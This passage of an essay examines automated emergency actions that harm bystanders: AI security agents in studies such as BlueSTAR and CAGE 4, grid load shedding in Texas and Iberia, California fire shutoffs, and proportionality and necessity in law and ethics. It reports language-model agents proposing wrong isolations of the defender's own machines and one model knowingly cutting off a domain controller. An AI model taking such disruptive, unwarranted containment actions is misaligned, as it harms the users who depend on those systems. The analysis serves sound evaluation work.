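Two other projects from 2026 include disruption in their scores. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a practice network connected to the controls of a power system. They first fed raw security logs from a live attack to GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, and recorded its proposed actions without carrying them out. Only 18 of its 469 proposals were correct, and 313 would have isolated the defender's own machine.

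The more capable Sonnet 4.6 did even worse in a smaller test. It proposed isolating a machine for each of 20 batches of logs, and all 20 proposals were wrong. Eleven would have cut off an important engineering workstation, and the other nine would have cut off a machine that the defender relied on.

The researchers then added software that grouped the log entries by the account responsible and picked out specific targets. With this help, GPT-4o-mini proposed four actions during the same kind of attack, all correct. Four actions are too few to establish an error rate, but the contrast suggests that much of the false containment came from how the evidence was presented. The models tested in OpenSec had to interpret logs and emails themselves, so similar preparation might have improved their scores.

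The complete BlueSTAR system uses fixed rules for clear threats and Sonnet 4.6 for ambiguous ones. Its score falls by up to 20% if it isolates or restarts machines where the attacker isn't present. Boboila and colleagues checked two runs in detail and found almost no disruption of this kind. However, a defender could isolate every healthy machine on the network and lose only 20% of its score.

The penalty also leaves out harm to people who depend on an infected machine. In one experiment, the language model isolated a domain controller to stop an attacker from stealing passwords, and wrote that it was accepting the loss of availability. That may have been the right choice. But because the attacker was on the controller, the scoring rule gives no penalty for isolating it, even if people who log in through it lose access.

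CAGE Challenge 4, a widely used simulator for training defenders, measures harm to users more directly. It deducts points when simulated users lose work or can't reach a service. It also deducts one point each time the defender orders a machine restored from a clean copy, as a flat penalty for the downtime. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) found in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that this penalty can distort the results. Each defending agent can do only one thing at a time, and the simulator discards any order it receives while the agent is busy. It still deducts the point if the discarded order was a restore.

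In one test, Rice and colleagues disabled the part of a defender that stops it from sending orders to busy agents. The defender carried out the same actions as before in all 100 episodes, but its average score fell from −136 to −282 because it sent 146 more restore orders per episode. The simulator discarded all the extra orders, so no user was worse off. The KTH experiment has a similar flaw, since it penalized a shutdown from the moment the defender ordered it, although some orders never took effect.

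The restore penalty also accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between the simulator's two leading defenders, mostly because one ordered more restores than the other. A better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes. By the criterion that KEEP, one of the two defenders, uses, 45.6% of its restores were correct, compared with 65.2% for a simple rule the researchers wrote. The rule still scored 333 points lower when it sent orders without checking whether the agents were busy, almost entirely because of the penalty. Anyone choosing a defender to protect users would need to see lost work and wrong restores separately.

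### Days without an attack

The scored trials in OpenSec, the KTH experiment and BlueSTAR all involved an attack, so they don't show how often an agent would act on a network where nothing is wrong. A deployed agent would spend most of its time on such a network. In *PocketAgents* (2026), language-model agents stopped the attack at the first machine in 13 of 18 trials, between 26 and 76 seconds after the model received its first prompt. That study also had no trials without an attack, so it doesn't measure how often the agents would block harmless traffic.

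*SIR-Bench* (2026) includes false alarms, but its agent only judged alerts and took no action to contain attacks. Across 794 test cases, the agent recognised 97.1% of the real attacks and dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. Human analysts typically dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms.

Because real attacks are rare, an agent with those error rates would mostly isolate the wrong machines if it acted on every alert it judged to be real. If one alert in 100 were real, the agent would carry out 97 correct containments and about 2,630 false ones for every 10,000 alerts. A human analyst who dismissed 80% of the false alarms and acted on all the remaining alerts would still carry out 1,980 false containments. An agent can therefore judge single alerts as well as human analysts do and still be far too unreliable to isolate a machine based on one alert.

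## Cutting power to protect the grid or prevent fires

For decades, automatic equipment on power grids has disconnected people who did nothing wrong. There is rarely doubt that the danger is real, because a protective relay measures the problem directly, while a security agent has to infer an attack from ambiguous logs. The difficult decisions on a grid are whom to disconnect, how many people to disconnect, and whether doing so will help.

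### Why a grid can fail in seconds

A grid stores very little electricity, so its power stations must produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. Large generators turn in step with the alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. If a big power station suddenly stops, the missing energy comes from the momentum of the generators still running, so they slow down and the grid's frequency falls.

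At first, the frequency falls at a rate of

Δ*P* × *f*₀ / (2*H*)

where Δ*P* is the missing power as a fraction of the generators' total capacity and *f*₀ is the normal frequency. The inertia constant *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could supply that full capacity. With a 10% deficit, a normal frequency of 50 Hz and an inertia constant of 4 seconds, the rate is 0.1 × 50 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing else responds, the grid loses 1 Hz in about 1.6 seconds. The 2 in the formula is there because stored energy depends on the square of the speed, so machines that lose 2% of their energy slow down by only about 1%.

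Power stations with spare capacity usually raise their output within seconds, and many motors draw less power as they slow. But frequency falls faster on a grid with fewer heavy spinning machines. If *H* were 2 seconds, the same deficit would lower the frequency by 1 Hz in 0.8 seconds. No person could read an alarm and approve a cut that quickly, let alone compare the customers on different circuits.

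A drop of 1 or 2 Hz can cause generators to disconnect to avoid damage. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a report by the US federal energy regulator, FERC, and the grid reliability standards body, NERC, gives the limits for Texas. A generator may disconnect after nine minutes at 59.4 Hz, after 30 seconds at 58.4 Hz, after two seconds at 58 Hz, and immediately at 57.5 Hz. Each disconnection increases the power deficit, which lowers the frequency further and causes more generators to disconnect.

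### Relays, prepared schemes and the choice of customers

Load shedding interrupts this spiral by reducing demand. Under-frequency relays in substations measure the frequency and open circuit breakers when it falls below a set level, typically within half a second. In the example above, the frequency would fall by another 0.3 Hz in that half-second, so engineers have to set the levels high enough to leave a margin.

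The relays act in stages. In Texas, they cut at least 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz, at least 15% in total by 58.9 Hz, and at least 25% by 58.5 Hz. If the deficit is 10%, cutting 5% halves it and slows the fall in frequency. Cutting 15% in total exceeds the deficit, so the frequency starts to rise, but a third of the people who lost power didn't need to lose it. Smaller steps would spare some of them. Some utilities in the central United States use five stages instead of three, while a few small municipal ones disconnect all their customers at once. Cutting too much can also drive the frequency too high and make generators trip. The grid operator SPP sets both a minimum and a maximum for each stage.

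A relay can't distinguish between the customers on its circuit, so local power companies choose the circuits beforehand. In Texas, they have to spread the cuts geographically, and they leave out some circuits that serve "critical loads", such as hospitals, police stations, water plants and customers with life-sustaining equipment at home. The choice is crude because a breaker cuts off everyone on a circuit, so people who live near a hospital may keep their power just because they share its line.

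Some customers volunteer to be disconnected. The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, can get up to 60% of its 2,300 MW emergency reserve from customers that disconnect automatically when the grid's frequency falls to 59.7 Hz, before the relays cut off anyone else. This is fairer than cutting off people who never agreed to it, but it doesn't provide nearly enough for a large emergency.

A remedial action scheme responds to a particular problem that engineers have studied in advance. For example, if a line overloads, the scheme might disconnect a generator or reduce its output before the line fails. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by a US electricity research institute, describes more elaborate schemes that measure conditions across a wide area and control power stations and batteries to stop instability. Because remedial action schemes act on the cause of a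 problem, they may prevent a frequency collapse without disconnecting any customers. However, they can only handle the combinations of events their designers thought of.

### Texas in February 2021

When frequency falls slowly enough, human operators can order the cuts. They did so in Texas in the early hours of 15 February 2021, when extreme cold was shutting down power stations while people turned up their heating. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, could import at most 1,220 MW from neighbouring grids, so it had to balance demand almost entirely with generators on its own grid.

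At 1:20 a.m., with reserves nearly gone, ERCOT ordered power companies to disconnect 1,000 MW of demand. Six minutes later, the frequency was back to 60 Hz, but then more generators failed. ERCOT ordered another 1,000 MW at 1:45 and 3,000 MW at 1:50, but the frequency dropped below 59.4 Hz a minute later, which started the nine-minute timers on many of the remaining generators. If the timers had run out, about 17,000 MW of generation would have disconnected, more than a quarter of what was still running, and the whole ERCOT grid might have lost power.

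The frequency bottomed out at 59.304 Hz, just above the 59.3 Hz at which automatic relays were set to cut power. Only a few relays tripped, cutting about 276 MW. But the frequency was low enough for generators to disconnect within minutes. The operators ordered power cuts, which raised it out of that range after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. They had ordered 10,500 MW of cuts by 2 a.m., and the frequency was back to normal two minutes later.

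In hindsight, a larger cut at 1:20 would have kept the grid further from collapse. But at 1:26, cutting those several thousand megawatts on a freezing night would have seemed to harm people unnecessarily. ERCOT's operators didn't know what would fail next, and they couldn't have learned it from measuring the grid's frequency.

The grid avoided a collapse, but the cuts peaked at 20,000 MW that evening and lasted for nearly three days. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power during the cold spell, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most of them in connection with the outages, from causes such as hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. These figures include outages caused by ice and fallen lines, so they don't measure how many people the load shedding killed.

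The power companies had planned to rotate the cuts so that each area would lose power briefly, but their plans assumed much smaller cuts. They also had to keep the critical circuits on and reserve circuits carrying at least 25% of demand for the automatic relays. With so few circuits left to switch between, they struggled to rotate the outages and had to use some of the reserved circuits, which would then have been unavailable to the relays if the frequency had fallen again.

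Protecting one group this way lengthens the outage for everyone else. Suppose a city has 100 equal circuits and has to keep 20 of them off. If all 100 can take turns, each is off for about five hours a day. If 50 are exempt, the other 50 are off for nearly ten. Five hours without heating is unpleasant for most people, but ten hours in a freezing house could be dangerous, so adding exemptions can put the people without one at greater risk.

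### Cutting off the gas that fed the power stations

Some circuits that should have been exempt from load shedding were not. Many Texas power stations burn natural gas, and the wells and processing plants that supply them use electricity. FERC and NERC found that most of the gas facilities they surveyed were not on the lists of critical loads. The grid operator, ERCOT, wouldn't know a facility was critical unless the facility had told its local power company. ERCOT did not anticipate that load shedding would cut off the gas supply to generators on its grid.

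A cut of this kind can increase the deficit it was meant to reduce. If a gas compressor uses 5 MW and keeps a 300 MW power station running, disconnecting it reduces demand by 5 MW but may then remove 300 MW of supply. A relay that measures only frequency can't detect this dependence, and a learned controller couldn't either unless its model of the grid included the gas network.

This loop explains only part of the gas shortage in Texas. Power outages caused 21.5% of the fall in gas production, according to FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations*, but this includes outages from power lines brought down by the weather. Freezing was a much larger cause. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60% had run into it by 14 February, before load shedding began. Outages caused 18.1% of the lost gas production that day and 21.6% on 17 February,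 the worst day for gas. Total losses also grew between those days, so the amount of gas lost to outages rose by more than these percentages suggest. Nobody knows how much of the gas lost to outages was due to load shedding.

But the mistake was easy to avoid. Some power companies further north had already marked the circuits that supplied gas facilities and kept them off their lists of circuits to cut. Two others contacted gas companies during the storm to make sure a power cut wouldn't shut down gas facilities. Texas passed a law that June requiring officials to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities that feed it, and update the map every year. The law also allows a gas facility to count as critical only if it has prepared to operate in severe weather. Otherwise, power companies might keep supplying a well that was going to freeze anyway, while cutting off people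 who needed the electricity.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

On 28 April 2025, the grid in Spain and Portugal collapsed even though load shedding worked as designed. More than 50 million people lost power, in some regions for up to 16 hours. The collapse began with a problem in voltage rather than frequency. Voltage, which is loosely like the pressure in a water pipe, can rise too high in one region even when the grid as a whole has enough power.

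*Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes how the blackout spread. At 12:32:57, rising voltage disconnected 355 MW of generation in Granada. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW across several provinces followed within about a second. These generators had been helping to hold the voltage down, so each loss pushed it higher and disconnected more of them. The Spanish and Portuguese grids fell out of step with the rest of Europe at 12:33:19, and by 12:33:21 their alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

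Once enough generators had disconnected, the frequency fell and triggered load shedding. According to *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the final report, the equipment disconnected pumps and ordinary customers in Spain and Portugal, and also industrial users in Portugal. The frequency still fell to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A*, and then the system collapsed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel found the relays met the applicable requirements, but their design could not stop a fast collapse caused by high voltage. In the panel's simulations, heavier spinning machines would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe either.

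Load shedding may even have made matters worse. Customers' demand helps to hold voltage down, partly because lightly loaded lines tend to push it up. EPRI warns that disconnecting customers when voltage is already too high can speed up a collapse. Its review was paid for by Iberdrola and Endesa, two Spanish power companies with an interest in how the blackout is explained, but the physics is not in dispute. According to Enlit World, the Spanish government also considered it possible, in its report, that load shedding had added to the surge. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), maintains that the cuts on its own high-voltage network worked correctly, but says it didn't have enough information to judge those on local networks.

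The relays probably did little harm to the people they disconnected, who would have lost power a few seconds later anyway. More importantly, the case shows that an emergency action can be automatic, well tested and correctly carried out, and still be the wrong response to the danger. The relays measured only frequency, so they could not detect that disconnecting people was the wrong response. The panel recommended that grid defences also react to fast changes in voltage.

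Disconnecting a circuit with rooftop solar can also make a shortage worse. Suppose the homes on one circuit use 6 MW at noon and their rooftop systems produce 8 MW. The circuit is then supplying the grid with 2 MW, which would be lost if it were disconnected. The panel suggested that relays check which way the power is flowing and leave such circuits connected. Rooftop solar may help explain why, according to EPRI, load shedding has disconnected less demand than expected in several recent emergencies around the world.

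Load shedding can be the right response and still be too small to prevent a collapse. On 4 July 2025, a line overload in the Czech Republic led to part of the country's grid separating from the rest. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that the separated area had far too little generation to meet its demand, and that load shedding could not prevent an immediate collapse.

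### A learned controller with a shield

Fixed relays fail in these ways because they follow a few simple rules. A controller that has learned from many simulated emergencies might recognise a voltage problem, or save the grid while disconnecting fewer people. It might also do something disastrous in a situation that was not in its training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) is an attempt to get the benefits while limiting this risk.

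Malik trained a neural network by trial and error on a small simulated grid with 14 connection points. At each step, the network could do nothing or disconnect one power line, which redirects electricity along other routes. A runtime shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if the simulation showed any line carrying more than 98% of its limit. In the "hierarchical" version, the network chose a broad goal and a lower layer turned it into a specific action.

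Malik then forced a line out of service at the start of each trial and measured how many of 200 steps the grid survived.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load, as a share of the limit | Average actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Plain network with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical network with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled the plain network's survival time, but lines still overloaded, which it was meant to prevent. This is probably because the shield always fell back on doing nothing, which may itself lead to an overload after a line has failed. Blocking harmful actions isn't enough when the grid needs someone to act to prevent an overload.

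The hierarchical network did best, but the shield blocked only one action in every four trials on average, so most of the improvement probably came from the network's better proposals. Malik didn't report the network's results in this test without the shield, which would have settled the question.

A second test used a larger grid, with 118 connection points, that the controllers had not been trained on. All four versions survived every trial, including the plain network with no shield. The plain network's average peak load was 88% of the limit, compared with 87% for the hierarchical network with the shield. This gives some support to the idea that a controller can move to an unfamiliar grid, but almost none to Malik's claim that the shield and the hierarchy are both essential. The paper still contains a note about replacing its placeholder figures, so these results need repeating before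 anyone relies on them.

None of the controllers could disconnect customers, so the study doesn't show whether a learned system would choose well which ones to cut off. Keeping the grid up protects everyone, but even if the controllers could disconnect customers, the score would not penalize cutting off a hospital more than cutting off a car park. A shield for load shedding would also have to finish its simulation well within the 1.6 seconds of the earlier example, and Malik acknowledges that a real grid would need fast and reliable models for this.

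Malik describes the use of such controllers on real grids as limited. There seems to be no public account of a learned controller disconnecting customers in an emergency on a live grid without a person's approval. A more plausible early use is suggesting which relays to arm. Every few minutes, a learned system could predict how much demand each circuit carries, which circuits are exporting solar power and which supply a gas plant, and base its suggestions on that. Operators would have minutes to notice a mistake, and the relays themselves would stay simple. According to EPRI, some grid operators already track in real time how much demand their relays could cut.

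### California's planned shutoffs

California's power companies cut off customers to prevent fires, even when the grid has plenty of electricity. Strong wind can break a power line or blow a branch onto it, and a spark in dry grass can start a fire that the same wind spreads. In November 2018, a worn transmission line belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the state's largest utility, started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E had warned nearby customers that it might switch off their power, but decided not to. The shutoff would probably not have prevented the fire, because PG&E did not yet shut off lines of that voltage.

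People decide whether to carry out a planned shutoff, usually with a day or more of warning from weather forecasts. Unlike a relay, they have time to compare harms. They also have to act on a prediction, because cutting power after a line has sparked in high wind may be too late. PG&E cut off more than 700,000 customer accounts in one shutoff in October 2019 and more than 900,000 in another that began later that month. The number of people affected was much larger, because an account often covers a whole household. Some accounts stayed off for over two days, since crews have to inspect a line before they switch it back on.

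The benefit of a shutoff is hard to measure because prevented fires can't be observed. After a shutoff, crews look for broken wires and branches on the lines, and the utilities simulate the fires that these might have caused. Counting every damaged spot as a prevented fire would exaggerate the benefit, since many would not have ignited anything. A shutoff also can only prevent fires from the lines it turns off. The Kincade Fire, which destroyed 374 buildings, started in October 2019 at a PG&E transmission line that was still on, although the company had switched off smaller lines in the area.

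People who depend on medical equipment face the most direct danger. A home ventilator or oxygen concentrator may have a battery that lasts a few hours, while a shutoff can last days. Electricity also keeps insulin cold, charges wheelchairs and pumps water from private wells. The utilities keep a list of customers who get cheaper electricity because of a medical need, and must make extra efforts to warn them. Eligible people who never signed up are not on it. During the shutoffs in October 2019, PG&E failed to warn roughly 50,000 customers, including more than 1,100 on the medical list, and its website broke down.

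Deaths are hard to attribute to shutoffs. A man in El Dorado County who used oxygen died minutes after PG&E cut his power that month. Many people blamed the shutoff, but the coroner attributed his death to heart disease. One such case can't settle whether shutoffs kill people, because an outage that slightly raises the risk for tens of thousands of ill people could cause several deaths without any being clearly traceable to it.

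### Fast-trip settings

Since 2021, PG&E has also set the protective equipment on its lines to cut power within about a tenth of a second when something touches them. Such equipment is normally set to delay the cutoff briefly, so that a passing contact can clear or a small fuse can isolate the damaged section. The faster cutoff lets less energy reach the ground, which makes a fire less likely.

PG&E reported 68% fewer ignitions in 2022 on lines with these settings than the average for 2018 to 2020, and 72% fewer in 2023. The utility was also trimming trees and replacing equipment in those years, which may explain part of the drop, but the drop is large enough to suggest that the settings work.

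The drawback is more outages, often over a larger area, because the equipment cuts power before the nearest fuse can isolate the fault. From late July to late October 2021, the settings caused more than 500 outages affecting over 560,000 customers, or about 1,100 customers per outage. A squirrel or a balloon could leave a whole valley without power for hours while crews checked the line. These outages are usually much shorter than planned shutoffs, but they come without warning, so someone on a ventilator can't arrange to stay with relatives beforehand and has to rely on whatever battery is already in the house.

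Comparing the two measures therefore requires more than counting customer-hours. Suppose 10,000 people lose power for 30 hours in a planned shutoff, and another 10,000 lose it for three hours each of the ten times a line trips. Both add up to 300,000 customer-hours. The long outage is worse for someone whose battery lasts eight hours and who has nowhere else to go, but the ten short ones are worse for someone with no battery.

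### Weighing outages against fires

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates these companies, has long insisted that they compare the harm a shutoff causes with the harm it prevents. In 2009, it rejected a shutoff plan from San Diego Gas & Electric because the company had not shown that the benefits outweighed the costs and risks to customers. It later allowed shutoffs as a last resort, but utilities must explain afterwards how they weighed the danger of fire against the danger of an outage.

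In June 2021, the commission found that PG&E, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric had all failed to weigh the harm to the public properly before the autumn 2019 shutoffs. Until they improved, it barred them from raising rates to recover revenue lost in future shutoffs. That September, it penalised PG&E $106 million for how it conducted the 2019 shutoffs, including the missing warnings. The June decision matters more for judging acceptable harm, because a company can break the rules by failing to weigh the harm against the benefit, even if the shutoff itself was justified.

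The utilities now use models that compare the expected damage from a fire with the expected harm from an outage, and in 2022 the commission told them to move to a method that expresses safety, reliability and financial losses in dollars. If a shutoff leaves 20,000 customers without power for 30 hours, and each hour costs a customer $10, the total is $6 million. The shutoff is then worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a $3 billion fire by more than 0.2 percentage points. If each hour costs a customer $50, it has to lower the chance by more than 1 percentage point. Neither hourly figure is obviously wrong, and nobody can measure the chance of a particular fire accurately enough to tell 0.2% from 1%.

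The estimates of deaths from outages are also weak. The utilities have based them partly on earlier blackouts, such as the one in the north-eastern United States in August 2003. That blackout mostly affected cities, and a model built on urban blackouts would leave out some of the dangers in the Californian hills. An outage there can shut down phone masts and well pumps, so residents may miss an evacuation warning or have no water if a fire starts for some other reason.

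Other critics think the models underestimate fires. The Mussey Grade Road Alliance, a residents' group in San Diego County, has objected that simulations often stop after eight hours, although the worst fires burn for days, and that they leave out deaths from smoke. If the critics on both sides are right, the errors might partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect that in a specific place on a given night.

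Another objection is that a utility has skewed incentives when it weighs the risk of a fire against the harm of an outage. Under Californian law, a utility may have to pay for the damage when its equipment starts a fire, even if it was not negligent. It pays much less when a shutoff spoils a customer's food or closes a shop. In 2023, the state's supreme court blocked a lawsuit by customers who said that PG&E's poor maintenance had made the 2019 shutoffs necessary, because the case would have interfered with the commission's authority. A utility that bears most of the cost of a fire and little of the cost of an outage will cut power too readily if it considers only its own losses. Jaguar Land Rover's incentives may have been roughly balanced, because it shared the costs of both acting and waiting with its suppliers. PG&E's incentives are not balanced, which is a good reason for someone other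 than the utility to decide how much weight to give an hour without power.

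## What emergency law and ethics permit

California's duty to weigh the harm of a shutoff is similar to duties in emergency law elsewhere. Lawyers usually do this weighing by answering a series of questions in a fixed order.

### The proportionality test

An agent deciding whether to isolate the hospital's records server would have four questions to answer.

1. Is there a real and urgent danger? The agent needs evidence that the process is ransomware and that it could spread before the engineer has looked.
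2. Will the action work? Isolating the server achieves little if the malware has already reached the pharmacy.
3. Is there a less harmful way? If a hold would stop the damage, the agent should not isolate the server.
4. Is the remaining harm excessive? Even the mildest action that works can do more harm than the danger would.

Lawyers often call all four together the proportionality test, although only the last concerns proportionality in the narrow sense. Following the order stops the agent from weighing harms too early. In the earlier example with a 0.3 probability of ransomware, an agent that compared only isolating and waiting would isolate the server, even though a hold has less than half the expected harm.

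The United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) address similar questions about governments that restrict people's rights. Experts adopted them in 1984 to guide how states use the main treaty on civil and political rights, according to *United Nation Cybercrime Treaty Negotiations*. An emergency measure must address an "actual, clear, present, or imminent danger", and its severity, duration and area must not exceed what the danger strictly requires. The government has to prove this, and its own judgement is not conclusive. Afterwards it should review the consequences and compensate people who suffered injustice.

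Ministers must meet most of the same tests under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Under *Part 2 Emergency powers*, they can make temporary laws if an emergency has begun or is about to begin, new rules are necessary to deal with it, and the need is urgent. Each rule must suit its purpose, and its effect must be "in due proportion" to the part of the emergency it addresses. The rules lapse after 30 days, or seven days after ministers present them to Parliament unless both Houses have approved them by then. Normally the monarch issues them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can act alone if waiting for the monarch might cause serious damage. The Institute for Government's *Government emergency powers and coronavirus* describes the Act as intended for a "catastrophic emergency", and ministers didn't use it even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

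The Act is more lenient than the Siracusa Principles in two ways that matter to bystanders. It requires only that the minister be "satisfied" that a rule is proportionate, and it allows rules that authorize destroying people's property without compensation.

Medicine's emergency norms, called crisis standards of care, apply when a disaster leaves hospitals without enough staff, beds or equipment. US guidance distinguishes contingency care, where staff improvise but patients do about as well as usual, from crisis care, where some patients will do worse. Hospitals should try contingency measures first. Moving the wards to paper is a contingency measure if the charts are ready, but could amount to crisis care if they aren't. Under the guidance, hospitals should also treat similar patients alike and explain their criteria openly. When ventilators run short, many plans leave the choice between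 patients to a triage officer who isn't treating any of them.

None of these norms gives a figure for excessive harm, so the hospital would have to set its own. The Siracusa Principles do list several rights that no government may suspend, even to save the nation, including the right to life and freedom from torture and slavery. A response agent can't treat the right to life as a ban on ever risking a death, because waiting may also risk one. But the hospital could decide that no number of lost office hours outweighs a serious risk to a patient's life.

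### Necessity in criminal law

Criminal law sometimes lets people break a rule to prevent something worse. The usual example is a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The best-known version of this defence is section 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962. As quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Justification*, the section justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid an evil, provided this evil is greater than the one the broken law is meant to prevent. The defence is unavailable if the law already covers the specific situation or the legislature plainly meant to exclude the defence.

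According to *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the judge or jury, rather than the defendant, decides which harm was lesser. The necessity defence is therefore more likely to succeed when the defendant was mistaken about facts than when the mistake was about values. Suppose an engineer disconnects the records server without permission, which could be a computer crime. The defence might still succeed if the engineer honestly mistook a backup job for ransomware. It would probably fail if the engineer was right about the ransomware but thought saving the billing records mattered more than saving the patients' drug charts.

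Section 3.02 is less clear when the danger is improbable. An agent following the action threshold would isolate the server at a 0.3 probability of ransomware, even though the process is probably harmless. Someone acting on those odds doesn't quite believe that the action is necessary to stop ransomware. A sensible answer is that the evil to avoid is the risk of ransomware, which exists even if the process turns out to be harmless. Otherwise the law would condemn someone who broke a window to get a child away from a gun that was probably unloaded.

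The defence is also weaker when the person helped to cause the emergency. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils*, a statute modelled on section 3.02, requires the harm to be imminent. It denies the defence to people who were reckless or negligent in creating the situation or in judging what was necessary, at least for offences that require only recklessness or negligence. A manager who gave an untested agent control of the records server might therefore lose the defence.

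Section 3.02 is more influential in classrooms than in courts. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* found that the US federal government and most states have refused to enact a general necessity defence, and that the states that have one restrict it heavily.

### A burning house and a ship in a storm

In tort law, which deals with compensation, a justified action can still leave someone to pay for the damage. American courts decided two cases differently on this point.

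On 24 December 1849, as a fire spread through San Francisco, the city's chief magistrate, John Geary, blew up a house and store to stop it while the owners were still carrying out their goods. A lower court awarded the owners $7,500, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). It held that a person who destroys a building in good faith, and under apparent necessity, to stop a city fire doesn't have to pay for it. The court reasoned that otherwise one stubborn owner could ruin the whole city. The owners also couldn't recover the value of goods they would have had time to save, because waiting for them to finish could have made the demolition useless.

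The fire reached the site within minutes, so the house would have burned anyway. This helped Geary, but he may not have needed it. In the California Supreme Court's *Dunbar v. Alcalde of San Francisco* (1850), referees found that another house blown up in the same fire had not been certain to burn. The city still owed the owner nothing, as the same court confirmed in *Correas v. City of San Francisco* (1851). These rulings do not let officials destroy property at will. In *Surocco*, the court required that the necessity be clearly shown in every case and hoped that the legislature would arrange compensation.

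In November 1905, a steamship finished unloading at a dock in Duluth as a storm's winds rose to 50 miles an hour. No tug would come, so the crew kept the ship tied up and replaced each rope as it wore through. The waves threw the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that staying was good seamanship but made the shipowner pay, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the dock's expense. The owner would have owed nothing if the ropes had snapped without negligence and the ship had hit another dock.

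Two judges dissented because they thought that the damage was an unavoidable accident and that anyone who builds a dock and lets ships use it accepts the risk of storms. I think the majority had the better argument, because the shipowner got the whole benefit of staying and could easily pay for the damage out of the ship's value.

The house in San Francisco was about to spread the fire to its neighbours, whereas the dock threatened nobody. In the hospital, isolating the infected server is like destroying the house. Taking over the maternity unit's healthy spare server to keep the pharmacy running would be more like using the dock, so the pharmacy should at least compensate the unit for its loss. The patients who lose their charts fit neither case neatly, because the infected server endangers other machines but the patients don't endanger anyone. Both cases also concern property, and a court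 might treat an injured patient differently. It would also have to decide who is liable for an AI agent's choices.

### The Birds Point levee

Geary had to improvise, but governments can also decide years in advance whose property they will sacrifice. The Birds Point–New Madrid Floodway is an area of Missouri farmland behind a levee on the Mississippi. It is part of a flood-control project that followed 1928 legislation, according to Midpage's *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2012). When the river is dangerously high, the US Army Corps of Engineers can breach the levee and flood the farms, which lowers the river and protects places upstream, such as Cairo, Illinois.

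The plan tied the breach to a reading of about 61 feet on the river gauge at Cairo. On 2 May 2011, with the river above that level, the Corps blew a hole in the levee. The breach still required a general's order, which came after crews had spent days moving explosives into place. Missouri had time to ask the courts to stop the plan, but it lost. The floodway stayed in operation until mid-June.

The government had long ago bought flowage easements, which are permanent rights to flood land, over most of the floodway's roughly 130,000 acres. It had none on about 20,000 acres, which it says would flood anyway. With an easement, the government pays the owner before the harm happens, and later buyers can find out about the risk and offer less for the land.

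Even so, more than 140 farmers sued (Insurance Journal, 2012). They argued that the government had taken their property without the compensation the US Constitution requires, and that it owed them for the sand and gravel the flood left on their fields. In 2012, Judge Nancy Firestone dismissed the constitutional claims because they rested on a single flood (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2013). The US Supreme Court then held, in a case about flooded trees in Arkansas, that temporary flooding can count as a taking, and Firestone reinstated the claims.

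The United States government replied in a brief that the farmers were not worse off, because the same land would have flooded behind the older levees without the project. In March 2017, Firestone refused to rule for either side without a fuller record. According to Midpage's *Big Oak Farms, Inc. v. United States* (2017), the farmers had to show that the project had caused more flooding than they would have had without it. If they did, the government had to show that the project's benefits to them outweighed the harm. Neither side had this evidence for each piece of land.

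The easements made the breach fairer but did not prevent the dispute. Rebuilding the levee also took two years and $50 million, according to AgWeb's *Birds Point Levee*, so the cost went well beyond the flooded crops. A hospital could have the same problem even if it agreed with its wards in advance on when to isolate the server. The wards might have accepted an hour of writing notes on paper but not the week of retyping them afterward.

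### Ethical positions on the hospital server

Compensation may settle who bears a loss, but some harms can't be repaid, and philosophers disagree about when it is right to cause them.

The simplest position is to minimise total harm. This supports the action threshold, so an agent with no hold available should isolate the server at any probability above 0.286. The main objection is that this position lets many small harms outweigh one terrible harm. Suppose isolating the server spares 2,000 office workers half an hour of disruption each but leaves one intensive care patient without a drug chart for 12 hours. If every hour counts the same, the agent should isolate the server, since doing so prevents 1,000 hours of disruption and causes 12. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that no number of minor inconveniences can justify leaving one person in serious danger. Someone who favours minimising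 total harm can give the patient's hours more weight, and can point out that societies accept some road deaths for the convenience of driving. The driving comparison has some force, but drivers mostly share the risk, whereas this patient bears all of it.

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, permits an action with a harmful side effect if the action isn't wrong in itself, the person intends only the good result, the harm isn't the means of achieving it, and the good is important enough to justify the harm. Isolating the server to cut off the malware meets these conditions. The wards' loss of access to their records is a side effect, since the plan would work just as well if every ward had a second copy. The doctrine would forbid the agent from leaving one ward's computers exposed to keep the intruder busy while it secured the others, even if this lowered the total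 harm, because that plan works only if the intruder attacks the ward.

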